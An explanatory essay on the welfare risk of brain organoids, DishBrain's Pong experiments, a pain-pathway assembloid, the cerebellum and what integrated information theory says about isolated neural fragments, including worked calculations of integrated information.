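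A regionalised organoid resembles one part of the brain, such as the thalamus. An unguided organoid develops mostly on its own and contains several regions, but its cell types appear in random places, and one region may form twice while another is missing. An assembloid is a set of regionalised organoids that have fused together. *Organizers in a dish* notes that growing the regions separately probably disturbs the chemical gradients and in-between areas that form where regions meet in an embryo.

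Organoids are small and immature. A typical one is at most the size of a pea. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* puts the limit of present techniques at roughly tens of millions of nerve cells, compared with 86 billion in an adult brain. Most have no blood vessels to bring oxygen to the centre, and they lack microglia, the brain's immune cells. They also have no body, usually no senses, and no working brainstem, which Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, gives as a reason to be sceptical about present organoids.

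Organoid activity can still look like that of a brain. In 2019 Trujillo and colleagues found that cortical organoids several months old alternated between silence and strong synchronised bursts, much as the brains of premature babies do. This is weak evidence of experience, because cortex might produce the same pattern just by forming its connections.

The alternative to an organoid is a flat culture, a single layer of neurons spread over a chip. It has even less of a brain's structure, but electrodes under the cells can stimulate and record from them, so the culture is easier to connect to a computer.

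### How DishBrain played Pong

The best-known flat culture is DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected to a version of the arcade game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). Kagan works at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne.

1. The team spread 800,000 to a million cells over a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. Some cultures came from the cortex of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells.
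2. Eight of the electrodes delivered the ball's position. The choice of electrode gave the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 per second as it reached the paddle's side.
3. Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the spikes in two sets of "motor regions" elsewhere on the chip. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
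4. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst, 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second.
5. When the paddle missed, the electrodes delivered pulses at twice the usual voltage, in random places and at random times, for four seconds. After a four-second pause the ball set off again in a random direction.

The cultures received no food, drug or dopamine as a reward. Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's co-authors. According to this theory, a living system acts so as to make its inputs less surprising. The surprise of an input with probability p is

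surprise = −log₂ p

so an input that was certain to come has a surprise of 0 bits, while a pulse that could equally well have come from any of eight electrodes has a surprise of 3 bits. If the theory is right, the neurons should change their firing in whatever way makes the random pulses rarer, and the way to do that is to hit the ball.

In the main experiment, the team compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the last fifteen. They used three controls: chips with fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a computer that moved the paddle at random. Across 399 sessions, only the cultures that received the ball's position had longer rallies later in the session, and in the last fifteen minutes they outperformed all three controls. In the first five minutes, the human cells had done worse than the chips without cells.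 Other measures were less clear. For example, human cultures ended with significantly more rallies of over three hits than the random computer, but not significantly more than the other two controls.

A second experiment varied what happened after a miss. The cultures improved when a miss triggered random pulses. When silence replaced the pulses, they didn't improve significantly over a session, but they did outperform cultures for which the ball kept bouncing after a miss.

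DishBrain is fairly good evidence that something in the dish adapted. Nobody trained a decoder to interpret the motor regions, so it avoids the main problem with the digital sphinx, the worm's connectome that seemed to walk in a fly's body. The software did rescale each region's activity, because a lopsided culture would otherwise have driven the paddle to one edge. But the sessions in the main experiment came from only nine mouse and eleven human cultures, and sessions with the same culture aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than 399 sessions would suggest. More seriously, no culture received random pulses unrelated to its misses. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation decoupled from the game as future work. Without it, one can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the feedback rather than the extra stimulation. The cultures also seemed to start from scratch in each session.

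DishBrain has more of the features relevant to welfare than most simulated fragments do. Its neurons are densely connected, its activity changes with use, and it comes to avoid a certain signal. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that the design may risk creating artificial suffering if one accepts the assumptions of DishBrain's makers.

A system can avoid something without disliking it, though. Sand on a vibrating plate, for example, collects where the plate is still. Kagan and colleagues suggest a mechanism for DishBrain that could work similarly: regular pulses may stabilise the connections that have just produced a hit, while random pulses disrupt those that have just produced a miss. Patterns of activity that lead to misses would then disappear. Nobody has shown that this is the whole explanation, but it accounts for the behaviour without assuming that the neurons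 feel anything good or bad.

### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper concluded that its neurons showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". It defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. That definition has little to do with pleasure or pain, and it would seem to include a retina that lowers its sensitivity in bright light.

Thirty neuroscientists objected in a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They described a widespread negative reaction among scientists, called it legitimate, and singled out the claim about intelligent and sentient behaviour. When the original paper appeared, a neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) called the work "super cool" but described what the neurons did as simple circuit responses.

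Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense, just as the literature on the free energy principle uses "surprise" and "belief" as names for mathematical quantities. They conceded that they had left out some earlier work their critics mentioned, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

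The critics were right to object to the word "sentience", because a technical definition can't stop readers from taking it to mean feeling when it appears in a title, and most ethicists who write about sentience also mean feeling. But the dispute was mainly about language, and its outcome doesn't affect the Pong results. Those results give little reason to think that DishBrain was sentient in the sense that matters for welfare.

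### From Pong to Doom

Cortical Labs launched a commercial version of its system, the CL1, in 2025. In February 2026 it released a video of about 200,000 human neurons on a CL1 playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes the play as clumsy, with the player's character dying often.

It isn't clear that the neurons themselves were playing Doom. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) draws on notes that Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the code, published with it. One program turns the game into electrical pulses, and another, the decoder, turns the neurons' spikes into moves. Both run on ordinary computers, and the system learns by reinforcement. Cole warns that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it learns to choose the moves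 itself, and therefore added settings that let others test whether the cells make any difference.

The Doom system has the same weakness as the digital sphinx, and it is much worse evidence of learning in neurons than the simpler Pong experiment. If software is playing the game, a more impressive game doesn't indicate a greater welfare risk.

### A pain pathway in a dish

Neither game involved anything like an injury, but a system that Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford published in 2025 does. *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* describes this system, which is the closest living counterpart to a simulated sensory pathway.

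When someone touches a hot stove, sensory neurons carry the signal from the skin to the spinal cord. Neurons there relay it to the thalamus, which passes it to touch cortex. Pașca's team grew an organoid for each of these four stages and placed them in a row. Goldman (2025), in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment*, reports that each organoid contained close to a million cells and that after about 100 days they had fused into an assembloid about a centimetre long. The neurons had formed working connections from each organoid to the next, and waves of activity began to travel spontaneously from the sensory end to the cortical end.

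The team then added capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli peppers burn, to the sensory organoid, which immediately set off waves. They also altered NaV1.7, a sodium channel found mainly on sensory neurons outside the brain. People with certain overactive variants of this channel feel searing pain from mild warmth, and people without a working version feel no pain. Assembloids with an overactive variant produced more frequent waves. When the team disabled the channel, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the four parts no longer fired in sync.

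The last result is relevant to modellers who want to test parts separately, because the sensory organoid's fault became obvious once it had to drive three other organoids. Checking only whether it fired would have revealed little wrong with it.

Pașca says that the assembloid doesn't feel pain because it lacks the regions that make pain unpleasant. This fits Rainville and colleagues' finding that the unpleasantness of pain corresponds to activity in the anterior cingulate rather than in touch cortex. In NHPR's *Pain pathway in a dish could aid search for new analgesic drugs* (2025), the neuroscientist Guo-li Ming, who wasn't involved, says that people have two major pathways carrying pain signals to the brain, while the model has only one. At most, then, the assembloid would probably register that something had happened at its sensory end. Even that is unlikely to involve experience, because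 the assembloid is also at an early fetal stage.

The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish* quotes Bannister, another outside researcher, as saying that such assembloids "cannot model the pain experience". The article adds that they lack the descending pathway, through which the brain acts back on the spinal cord. The missing pathway is a less convincing reason to think the assembloid feels nothing, since it mainly turns pain signals up or down. Its absence would matter more if someone added tissue resembling the cingulate, because the result might have the circuitry for unpleasantness without the usual means of damping it.

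That prospect is close. *Recreating the human brain*, a 2026 review, describes assembloids that join cortex to the striatum, a deeper region involved in motivation. Pașca says that researchers don't need to know in detail how a circuit assembles, because organoids placed together correctly connect on their own. So a laboratory could produce a circuit for unpleasantness without designing one.

### Should anyone assume that organoids are conscious?

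Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* that there is no good reason to take seriously the possibility that organoids with no senses and no means of acting are conscious. Because experts disagree about which theory of consciousness is right, Croxford and Bayne base their argument on two conditions that they think most theories should accept.

The first is that a brain can support consciousness only if it has a history of sensing and acting through a body. Every brain known to be conscious has had such a history, and it shapes how a brain develops. People born with cataracts in both eyes never see normally if the cataracts are removed after age ten, but people who develop cataracts as adults recover normal vision as soon as they are removed, even decades later. People who dream or are given ketamine had years of ordinary experience first, so they are not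 counterexamples.

This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Until recently every brain, conscious or not, had a body, so the fact that all conscious ones did is little evidence that a body is necessary. And people who grew up with cataracts do see something after surgery. Their case shows that early experience shapes what vision is like, but not that a brain without early experience would have no experience at all.

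Croxford and Bayne's second condition is that a conscious system must represent things. They hold that a pattern represents something only if another process uses it that way. Seaweed that happens to spell "dragon" on a beach isn't a word unless someone reads it. Similarly, an isolated organoid's activity doesn't seem to represent anything, since nothing in the organoid uses it to keep track of anything. Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that defenders of integrated information theory would reject both conditions.

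Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, instead recommend assuming that something is conscious if theories disagree about whether it is and treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good. Researchers can then skip asking whether organoids have experiences and ask what kind they might have, especially whether any could be pleasant or unpleasant. Niikawa and colleagues think this second question is easier to answer. They accept that harm to other people, such as patients who lose out on new drugs, could be a reason to drop the assumption.

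Croxford and Bayne reply that at least one serious theory allows for consciousness in thermostats, and nobody wants to take precautions for thermostats. They would take precautions only if consciousness is possible under assumptions that most experts share. Niikawa and colleagues could answer that their second question rules out precautions for thermostats, because even a conscious thermostat presumably couldn't feel pain.

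Their proposal sets P(conscious) to 1 in the formula for welfare risk, so the result depends only on the other two terms. This is useful for deciding which parts not to add to a fragment, but it is a bad way to compare fragments, because a system with a one-in-a-million chance of being conscious gets the same score on the first term as a system with an even chance. That difference is usually what a laboratory most needs to know when choosing between experiments.

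However, Croxford and Bayne's case against organoid consciousness excludes organoids implanted in animals or connected to robots and computers, which raise the most questions. They say there may be a strong case for precaution with these. DishBrain is a flat culture, but it is also connected to a computer. The pain assembloid falls between these systems and isolated organoids, since it has sensory neurons but no way to act on anything.

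Official guidance is more relaxed. In its 2021 guidelines, the International Society for Stem Cell Research found no evidence of consciousness or pain in neural organoids that would justify specialised review, though it asked researchers to watch for ethical issues as organoids mature or as laboratories join several together. It also criticised unfounded public claims about what organoids can think or feel. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues that dismissing the possibility is premature. The guidelines seem right about single organoids, but their caution about joining organoids deserves more weight now that the pain assembloid exists.

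### A simulated pathway compared with the living one

Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, a software model of the same four-part pathway would get the same protection as the assembloid, which is very little. Whether that is fair depends on how alike the two are.

The material counts in the simulation's favour, because human neurons can certainly support consciousness and software may not be able to.

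One reason to think the assembloid feels nothing is that it resembles an early fetus. This applies less to emulated circuits, because modellers usually take their data from animals after birth. The Blue Brain column, for example, is based on two-week-old rats. A model that copied an adult's wiring would also copy the effects of the adult's experience, so it might satisfy Croxford and Bayne's first condition even though it had never had a body. Their second condition would be harder to meet, because copying the wiring of touch cortex doesn't supply the other regions that use its signals.

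Modellers also have far more control over a circuit's input than experimenters working with living cultures. DishBrain's makers could control only eight stimulating electrodes independently, and couldn't tell whether a pulse was reaching a neuron's body or its branches. A modeller can set the input to every synapse, and so can study how the pathway handles touch without simulating an injury. But a simulated injury could continue for as long as the computer kept running, whereas DishBrain's cells did not tolerate sessions of more than an hour and a half, probably because the dish warmed up and its fluid evaporated.

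Speed and copying make this worse. At 100 times natural speed, a simulated culture would finish a 20-minute game of Pong in 12 seconds, and one machine could run 7,200 games a day. Pașca's team has to wait months for each new batch of assembloids. On the other hand, a finding about one copy of a simulated pathway applies to every copy that receives the same input, while living assembloids differ from one another, so a finding about one may not hold for the next.

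The biggest advantage of software is that a modeller can inspect every variable. DishBrain recorded from 1,024 electrodes at a time, about one for every thousand cells, and an organoid may contain cell types that nobody meant to grow. In a simulation, the modeller can record every voltage and can be certain that there is no dopamine if nobody wrote code for it. None of these readings would directly show whether the pathway felt anything. But Pașca's argument that the assembloid feels no pain depends on what is missing from it, and a modeller can check what is missing much more thoroughly in a simulation.

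## Why the cerebellum seems to add nothing to consciousness

The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the skull, holds about 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons. The cortex has roughly eight times the mass but only about 16 billion neurons. People who lose part or nearly all of their cerebellum to a stroke or injury walk unsteadily, slur their speech and coordinate their movements badly, but they do not complain of being less conscious, as Tononi and Koch (2014) point out in *Consciousness*. A huge number of connected living neurons is evidently not enough to make a structure important to a person's consciousness. It is less clear whether we can infer anything from this about what such a structure would feel on its own.

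### Living without a cerebellum

A few people are born with no cerebellum. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed no cerebellar tissue. She had first stood unaided at four and walked at seven, and nobody could understand her speech until she was six. She had never run or jumped. She was married with a daughter, and her doctors judged her mental impairment to be mild.

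*Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes an accountant who came in with back pain and a retired mechanic who came in with headaches. Both had had poor balance since childhood, and neither knew they had no cerebellum.

These people are plainly conscious, but the condition affects their minds. *Small but Mighty*, a 2024 review, calls it a "neuromyth" that people without a cerebellum can move and think normally, since both were impaired in every well-studied case. In *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*, Wu, Yao and colleagues tested someone with no cerebellum who could not learn to blink in response to a signal and misjudged intervals of time.

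Damage to cerebellar tissue in adulthood often has worse effects than being born without that tissue, according to *Is unilateral cerebellum sufficient?* (Deng, Tao and colleagues, 2024). In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described a pattern of such effects, the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. Patients have trouble with planning, spatial reasoning and language, and their emotions become blunted or inappropriate. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) cites a 38-year-old who had hallucinations and uncontrollable bursts of emotion after surgeons removed a tumour from the cerebellum. Most of the cerebellum may be devoted to thinking rather than movement. Nico Dosenbach, whose team mapped it by scanning volunteers for hours, put the share devoted to thinking at 80% in WashU Medicine's *Mind's quality control center found in long-ignored brain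 area*.

The cerebellum clearly affects what people think and feel. Coppola believes that neuroscientists have dismissed it too quickly, because its activity differs between conscious and unconscious people and magnetic stimulation of it changes how accurately people perceive things. *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state* (2024) reports that anaesthetised animals recovered faster when light was used to activate their Purkinje cells, which carry signals out of the cerebellum's outer sheet. But this effect went through the motor cortex, and the other findings could also reflect the cerebellum's influence on the cortex. Coppola still concludes from the people born without a cerebellum that consciousness doesn't strictly require one.

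Cerebellar damage may cause subtler changes in consciousness that have gone unnoticed. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, a 2019 review, found no studies of how such damage alters the flow of conscious thought, although researchers had studied it in people with hippocampal damage.

### How a signal crosses the cerebellum

The cerebellum consists of a folded outer sheet, the cerebellar cortex, and several clusters of neurons beneath it, the deep nuclei. A signal usually takes this route:

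1. Mossy fibres bring in signals from the senses, and from the cerebral cortex by way of the pons, a part of the brainstem. They excite granule cells, which are tiny and extremely numerous.
2. Each granule cell sends an axon towards the surface, where it splits and runs in both directions as a parallel fibre. It excites the Purkinje cells that it passes.
3. Purkinje cells add up these inputs. They provide the only output from the cerebellar cortex, and that output inhibits the deep nuclei.
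4. The deep nuclei fire steadily by default, so they fire more when Purkinje cells slow down and less when they speed up. They pass the result to the brainstem and thalamus.
5. Climbing fibres from another brainstem structure, the inferior olive, reach the Purkinje cells separately. They often signal an error, such as an image slipping across the retina, and this changes the strength of the parallel-fibre synapses so that the next response is more accurate.

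This circuit repeats across the whole sheet. In *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) modelled each square millimetre with 819,200 granule cells and 1,024 Purkinje cells. Granule cells make up 99% of the model's neurons, and each can contact Purkinje cells only within a strip 1 mm long and 0.1 mm wide.

Several theories of consciousness exclude the cerebellum because of this layout. Recurrent processing theorists look for feedback between stages of perception, which the cerebellum doesn't have. It also doesn't broadcast information as global workspace theory requires, since each patch mostly sends its results to its own targets. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, argues that distant patches barely interact, so the cerebellum forms many small units with little integrated information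 rather than one large unit with a lot.

The cerebellum also contains feedback loops, so describing it as a one-way system is too simple. Granule cells excite Golgi cells, which inhibit granule cells. When Yamaura and colleagues gave their model a constant input, this loop kept changing which granule cells were active, so the activity depended on what had happened earlier as well as on the current input. Purkinje cells and their inhibitory neighbours also act on one another. In living animals, some neurons in the deep nuclei send axons back to the cerebellar cortex, a connection the model leaves out. A much longer loop runs from the cerebral cortex through the pons to the cerebellum and back through the thalamus.

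A theory that required only some recurrence therefore could not exclude the cerebellum. The argument that cerebellar patches work separately is stronger, because the internal loops mostly return signals close to where they started. Tononi extends this argument to the long loop, which runs as many parallel channels that can influence the cortex without becoming part of the conscious system. The strength of this extension depends on how separate the channels are.

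### Could a cerebellum have experiences of its own?

As with the retina, patients' reports describe only their own experience and can't rule out a separate one that the rest of the brain doesn't detect. Let C be the claim that human cerebellums have experiences of their own, and R the report of someone born without one that they are conscious. By Bayes' rule,

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

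The report is equally likely whether or not C is true, so the first bracket is about 1 and the odds of C do not change.

The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks we should take seriously the possibility that there is experience in the cerebellum. His *Hidden Qualia* argues that people may have experiences they can't detect by introspection, and the cerebellum is one of its main examples. The cerebellum uses information about limb position, muscle tension and balance to guide action. Its neurons work by the same basic mechanisms as those of the cortex, and Shiller considers it at least as complex as the brain of a simple vertebrate. It also has relatively few connections to the areas that probably handle introspection, so we wouldn't expect to notice any experiences it had. Shiller concludes that the case for experience in the cerebellum is about as strong as the case for it in simple vertebrates.

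Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine a more general argument with two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they ran in isolation.
2. Any part that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious inside a larger conscious brain.

Together, these two premises imply that an ordinary brain contains several conscious systems. Fischer and colleagues give both a low probability. But a modeller who runs a cerebellum by itself has to worry about the first premise even if the second is false. Anyone who infers that an isolated cerebellum feels nothing because a connected one feels nothing is relying on the second premise. Under integrated information theory, that premise is false, because joining a part to a larger whole can end the part's separate experience.

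The best reply to Shiller is about how the cerebellum is organised. Fischer and colleagues point out that although a human brain has about 420,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, this gives no reason to think it contains 420,000 groups of neurons organised like a fly's brain. A fly's brain evolved to keep a fly alive, while parts of a human brain evolved to do particular jobs for the rest of that brain.

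The same reply works against Shiller's comparison with simple vertebrates, because being as complex as a fish's brain doesn't give the cerebellum that brain's functions. A fish's brain has to wake the fish up, weigh food against danger and settle on one action for the whole body. A patch of cerebellum adjusts the timing and accuracy of something that other regions have started. As far as anyone knows, no part of the cerebellum combines the results from all the patches or chooses between goals.

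One could object that this reasoning is circular, because Tononi's theory was partly meant to explain why the cerebellum matters so little to consciousness. The theory's conclusion about the cerebellum therefore isn't independent evidence. Fischer and colleagues make a related point about theories based on what people report: a feature that reliably accompanies reported experience in humans may not be enough to determine which other systems have experiences.

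Sleep, however, provides some independent support for the importance of organisation. Tononi notes that cortical neurons fire at about the same average rate in deep sleep as in quiet wakefulness. Their number doesn't change either. But in deep sleep the neurons keep falling silent together, and experience often seems to be absent. So the way neurons interact seems to matter even when their number and average activity stay the same. This evidence still comes from people who can report, so it justifies a low probability, rather than zero, that an isolated cerebellum is conscious.

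On most views, an isolated cerebellum could be harmed only if it could also feel good or bad. The error signals in its climbing fibres are the most obvious candidate for the source of such feelings, but an error signal can change how a circuit responds without being unpleasant, just as random pulses may have changed the connections in DishBrain without causing any unpleasant feeling.

### A reflex with 68 billion neurons

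Yamaura and colleagues ran their model on all 82,944 processors of the K computer, then Japan's leading supercomputer. The model had 68.6 billion neurons, about as many as a human cerebellum, and 5.4 trillion synapses. It used point neurons, and its synapses were fixed, so it couldn't learn. Simulating one second of brain time took 578 seconds.

The team tested it on the optokinetic response, the reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. They gave it a signal that rose and fell like the speed of the scene, but left out the error signal from the retina. The Purkinje cells fired between 50 and 80 times a second, within the range that other researchers had recorded in several species. Other parts were less realistic. At rest, for example, the Golgi cells fired only once every ten seconds, while in rodents they fire at least twice a second.

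The K computer could simulate so many neurons because the cerebellum's connections are mostly short. The program divided the sheet into square tiles and gave each processor one tile, so each processor had to exchange spikes only with its neighbours. Yamaura and colleagues warn that the method depends on a network having few long-range connections. The scarcity of such connections in the cerebellum is also a main reason to doubt that it could be conscious.

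The later simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku, which the University of Electro-Communications (2025) puts at 9 million neurons, makes a useful comparison.

| | Human-scale cerebellum on K | Mouse cortex on Fugaku |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 68.6 billion | 9 million |
| Synapses | 5.4 trillion | 26 billion |
| Average synapses per neuron | About 79 | About 2,900 |
| Neuron model | One compartment | Hundreds of compartments |
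| Long-range connections | Almost none | Between 86 regions |

If welfare risk were proportional to the number of neurons, a simulated human cerebellum would be about 7,600 times as worrying as a simulated mouse cortex. If it were proportional to the number of synapses, the cerebellum would still be about 200 times as worrying. Neither simulation is likely to feel anything, but under theories that exclude the cerebellum from consciousness, the mouse cortex is the greater risk. If those theories are right, an ethics committee that reviewed only simulations with more than a billion neurons would review the cerebellum and miss the riskier mouse cortex.

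Fischer and colleagues consider a rule that counts one conscious subject for every 220 million neurons, roughly the number in a chicken. By that rule, the K simulation would contain about 310 subjects while performing a single eye reflex. They see no compelling reason to think that a brain with more neurons has more intense feelings either. Extra neurons may just allow finer perception or more precise movement.

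Neuron counts can still help compare fragments with the same organisation. A whole simulated cortex is more worrying than one column of it, partly because it is bigger. But size is a poor guide even to what a cerebellum can do. *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* (Gosui and Yamazaki, 2016) simulated five days of learning with a model of just over a million neurons, while the 68-billion-neuron model couldn't learn.

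Yamaura and colleagues say that a human-scale cerebellum would complete 80% of a human-scale brain simulation. This is true by neuron count, so someone emulating an adult's brain might be tempted to save most of the work by leaving the cerebellum out. If the emulation could otherwise be conscious, it probably still would be without a cerebellum. But it would be more like an adult who had lost their cerebellum than someone born without one, so it might have blunted emotions or uncontrollable outbursts.

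## What integrated information theory says about a fragment on its own

Most theories of consciousness describe something a brain does, such as broadcasting information, but do not make clear how many systems within one brain might be doing it. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, includes a rule for deciding which groups of neurons are conscious subjects. Under this rule, a group of neurons that is not a subject inside a brain can become one when someone cuts it out.

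### How the theory picks out a subject

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from features they think every experience must have, and turn each into a requirement, or postulate, for the physical system that has the experience. The system must have causal power (existence), and must have it over itself (intrinsicality). Its present state must specify a particular cause and a particular effect (information). It must do this as a whole and not as a collection of separate parts (integration), and it must have definite borders (exclusion). Its parts must have causes and effects of their own, whose overlaps give the experience its structure (composition).

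To measure integration, one divides the system into parts, replaces some of the signals between them with random noise, and checks how much causal power the system loses. The loss from a given division is

φ = w × log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability of a particular change of state in the intact system and q its probability in the divided one. The calculation runs once for the next state and once for the previous one, and the smaller result counts. For the next state, the weight w is simply p. For the previous state, w is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the system really came from there.

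The theory considers the possible ways to divide a system and uses the one that disrupts it least, relative to the number of connections that division could have cut. The loss from this division is the system integrated information, φs. If some part of the system can't influence the rest, or the rest can't influence it, separating that part loses nothing and φs is zero. Purely one-way circuits therefore have a φs of zero, which is another reason not to worry much about retinas.

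A brain contains a vast number of overlapping groups of neurons with φs above zero. Under the exclusion postulate, a group S is a complex, and so a subject, only if

φs(S) > φs(S′) for every other group S′ that shares a unit with S

Groups that are not complexes have no experience of their own, however integrated they are. A separate quantity, Φ, measures how much experience a complex has. It is the sum of the integrated information of all the causes and effects that the complex's parts specify, and of the overlaps between them.

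Neither number shows whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant. Albantakis and colleagues leave mood off their list of essential features because an experience without mood is conceivable. A complex could therefore have an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, like the imaginary patch of visual cortex that experiences a grey edge.

### How a cut can create a subject

A group of neurons in a waking cortex may have a fairly high φs and still not be a subject, because it belongs to a larger complex whose φs is higher. If a surgeon removes the group, it is no longer part of that larger complex. The group then becomes a complex itself, as long as no smaller group inside it has a higher φs.

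This can happen without any change inside the group. The calculation already treats everything outside a group as background, so a fragment that keeps receiving the same steady input can have much the same φs as before.

Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a five-unit network that is a single complex, so no four of its units form a subject. When they permanently fix one unit in its "off" state, the other four become a complex.

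A unit that happens to be off is different, because it could have been on, and its silence affects what the system does next. Tononi and Koch conclude that a nearly silent cortex could still have experiences, but that neurons that a drug prevents from firing would contribute nothing. If they are right, keeping a living slice quiet does not rule out experience unless its neurons are also unable to respond.

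Some cuts create no new subject. Albantakis and colleagues describe another network, which has three pairs of units with strong connections within each pair and weak ones between pairs. Each pair is already a complex, so separating the pairs doesn't change the number of subjects. The researchers suggest that the cerebellum may be organised like this.

The rule also applies to joining fragments. Tononi and Koch predict that if the traffic between a person's two hemispheres gradually declined, one mind would become two at a precise point. They also predict that if engineers connected two people's brains strongly enough, a single mind would replace the original two. Similarly, two organoids that fuse into an assembloid might remain two subjects until the connections between them passed a threshold, when a single subject would replace both.

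### A ring whose pieces fall apart

Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that certain rings of any size are complexes. The ring has N units, each of which is on or off. At every step, unit z looks at itself and its next two neighbours clockwise:

x′(z) = x(z) XOR x(z+1) XOR x(z+2)

The unit turns on if an odd number of the three are on. Mayeux proved that every ring of at least eight units whose size isn't a multiple of three has a φs of at least 4. A part with n ≥ 2 units has a φs of at most 4n/(n + 1), which is always below 4, so the ring is a complex and none of its parts is.

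Under integrated information theory, an arc cut from the ring does not become a subject just because it no longer has to compete with the whole. Suppose someone keeps only units 1 to 6 of a ring of ten. Unit 6 takes input from itself and from units 7 and 8, but the last two are gone. Unit 5 still takes input from unit 6, unit 4 from units 5 and 6, and so on down to unit 1. Signals can therefore travel from unit 6 to unit 1, but they can't get back, because the return path in the full ring ran through units 10, 9, 8 and 7.

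Cutting unit 6's inputs from the rest of the arc now makes no difference, so the arc's φs is zero. Each unit still takes input from itself, and some versions of the calculation would count it as a minimal complex on its own, though Mayeux's version scores single units at zero.

The same happens to any arc that is missing two or more adjacent units. If only unit 10 is missing, unit 9 still receives input from unit 1 across the gap, so signals can travel all the way round. That nine-unit arc can have a φs above zero, but no higher than 3.6.

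### A pair that survives the cut

Cortical neurons often connect in both directions, so a network with two-way connections is a better guide to a slice of cortex. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, analysed one with four units, A, B, C and D, in a circle. Each unit gives a weight of 0.4 to the unit before it, 0.3 to the unit after it, 0.2 to itself and 0.1 to the unit opposite. It turns on with probability

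P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3m))

where m is the weighted sum of its inputs, counting "on" as +1 and "off" as −1. When all four units are off, the network has a φs of 0.339. By the same formulas, every smaller group scores well below this, so the whole network is the complex.

Now cut out A and B, and hold the inputs that used to come from C and D at "off". One can work out the pair's φs by hand:

1. The weakest link is the connection from B to A. While it is intact and both units are off, A stays off with probability 0.953.
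2. If a coin toss replaces B's signal, that probability falls to 0.861. B's own inputs are intact, so its probability doesn't change.
3. The logarithm is log₂(0.953 / 0.861), or about 0.147.
4. Given that both units are off now, the probability that both were off one step earlier is 0.395.
5. The loss is 0.395 × 0.147, or about 0.058. The same calculation for the next state gives 0.133, so the smaller figure of 0.058 is the pair's φs.

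A or B alone scores about 0.039, less than the pair's 0.058, so the isolated pair is a complex. In Marshall and colleagues' version of the theory, the pair has the same score inside the network, but it isn't a complex there because the whole network scores higher. Mayeux uses a later convention for the units outside a group, under which the pair's scores in isolation and inside the network could differ.

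The pair shows only that isolation can create a subject. But a living slice of cortex has many loops, and some group of its neurons must have the highest φs. On this theory, the slice therefore almost certainly contains at least one subject, though how much that subject experiences is unknown and could be tiny. Tononi and Koch accept that even a light sensor wired to a one-bit memory has a minimal experience, which they compare to the little heat left in matter one degree above absolute zero.

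The state of the tissue also matters. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that in deep sleep, neurons' tendency to fall silent breaks the cortex into temporarily separate parts. If the slow waves in a disconnected hemisphere have the same effect, the hemisphere may contain many small complexes and no large one.

### Why a simulated slice would not count

None of this applies to a slice simulated on an ordinary computer, because the theory ties consciousness to the causal power of the physical hardware. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that the properties the theory relies on are neither computational nor specific to living things. The theory is therefore neither functionalist nor biological naturalist.

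One could calculate φs for the neurons in a model, but Tononi and Koch would regard the result as a simulated value. To find out whether the computer running the model was conscious, one would have to analyse its transistors. Each transistor interacts directly with only a few others, so Tononi and Koch expect the computer to break up into many tiny complexes, whatever program it is running.

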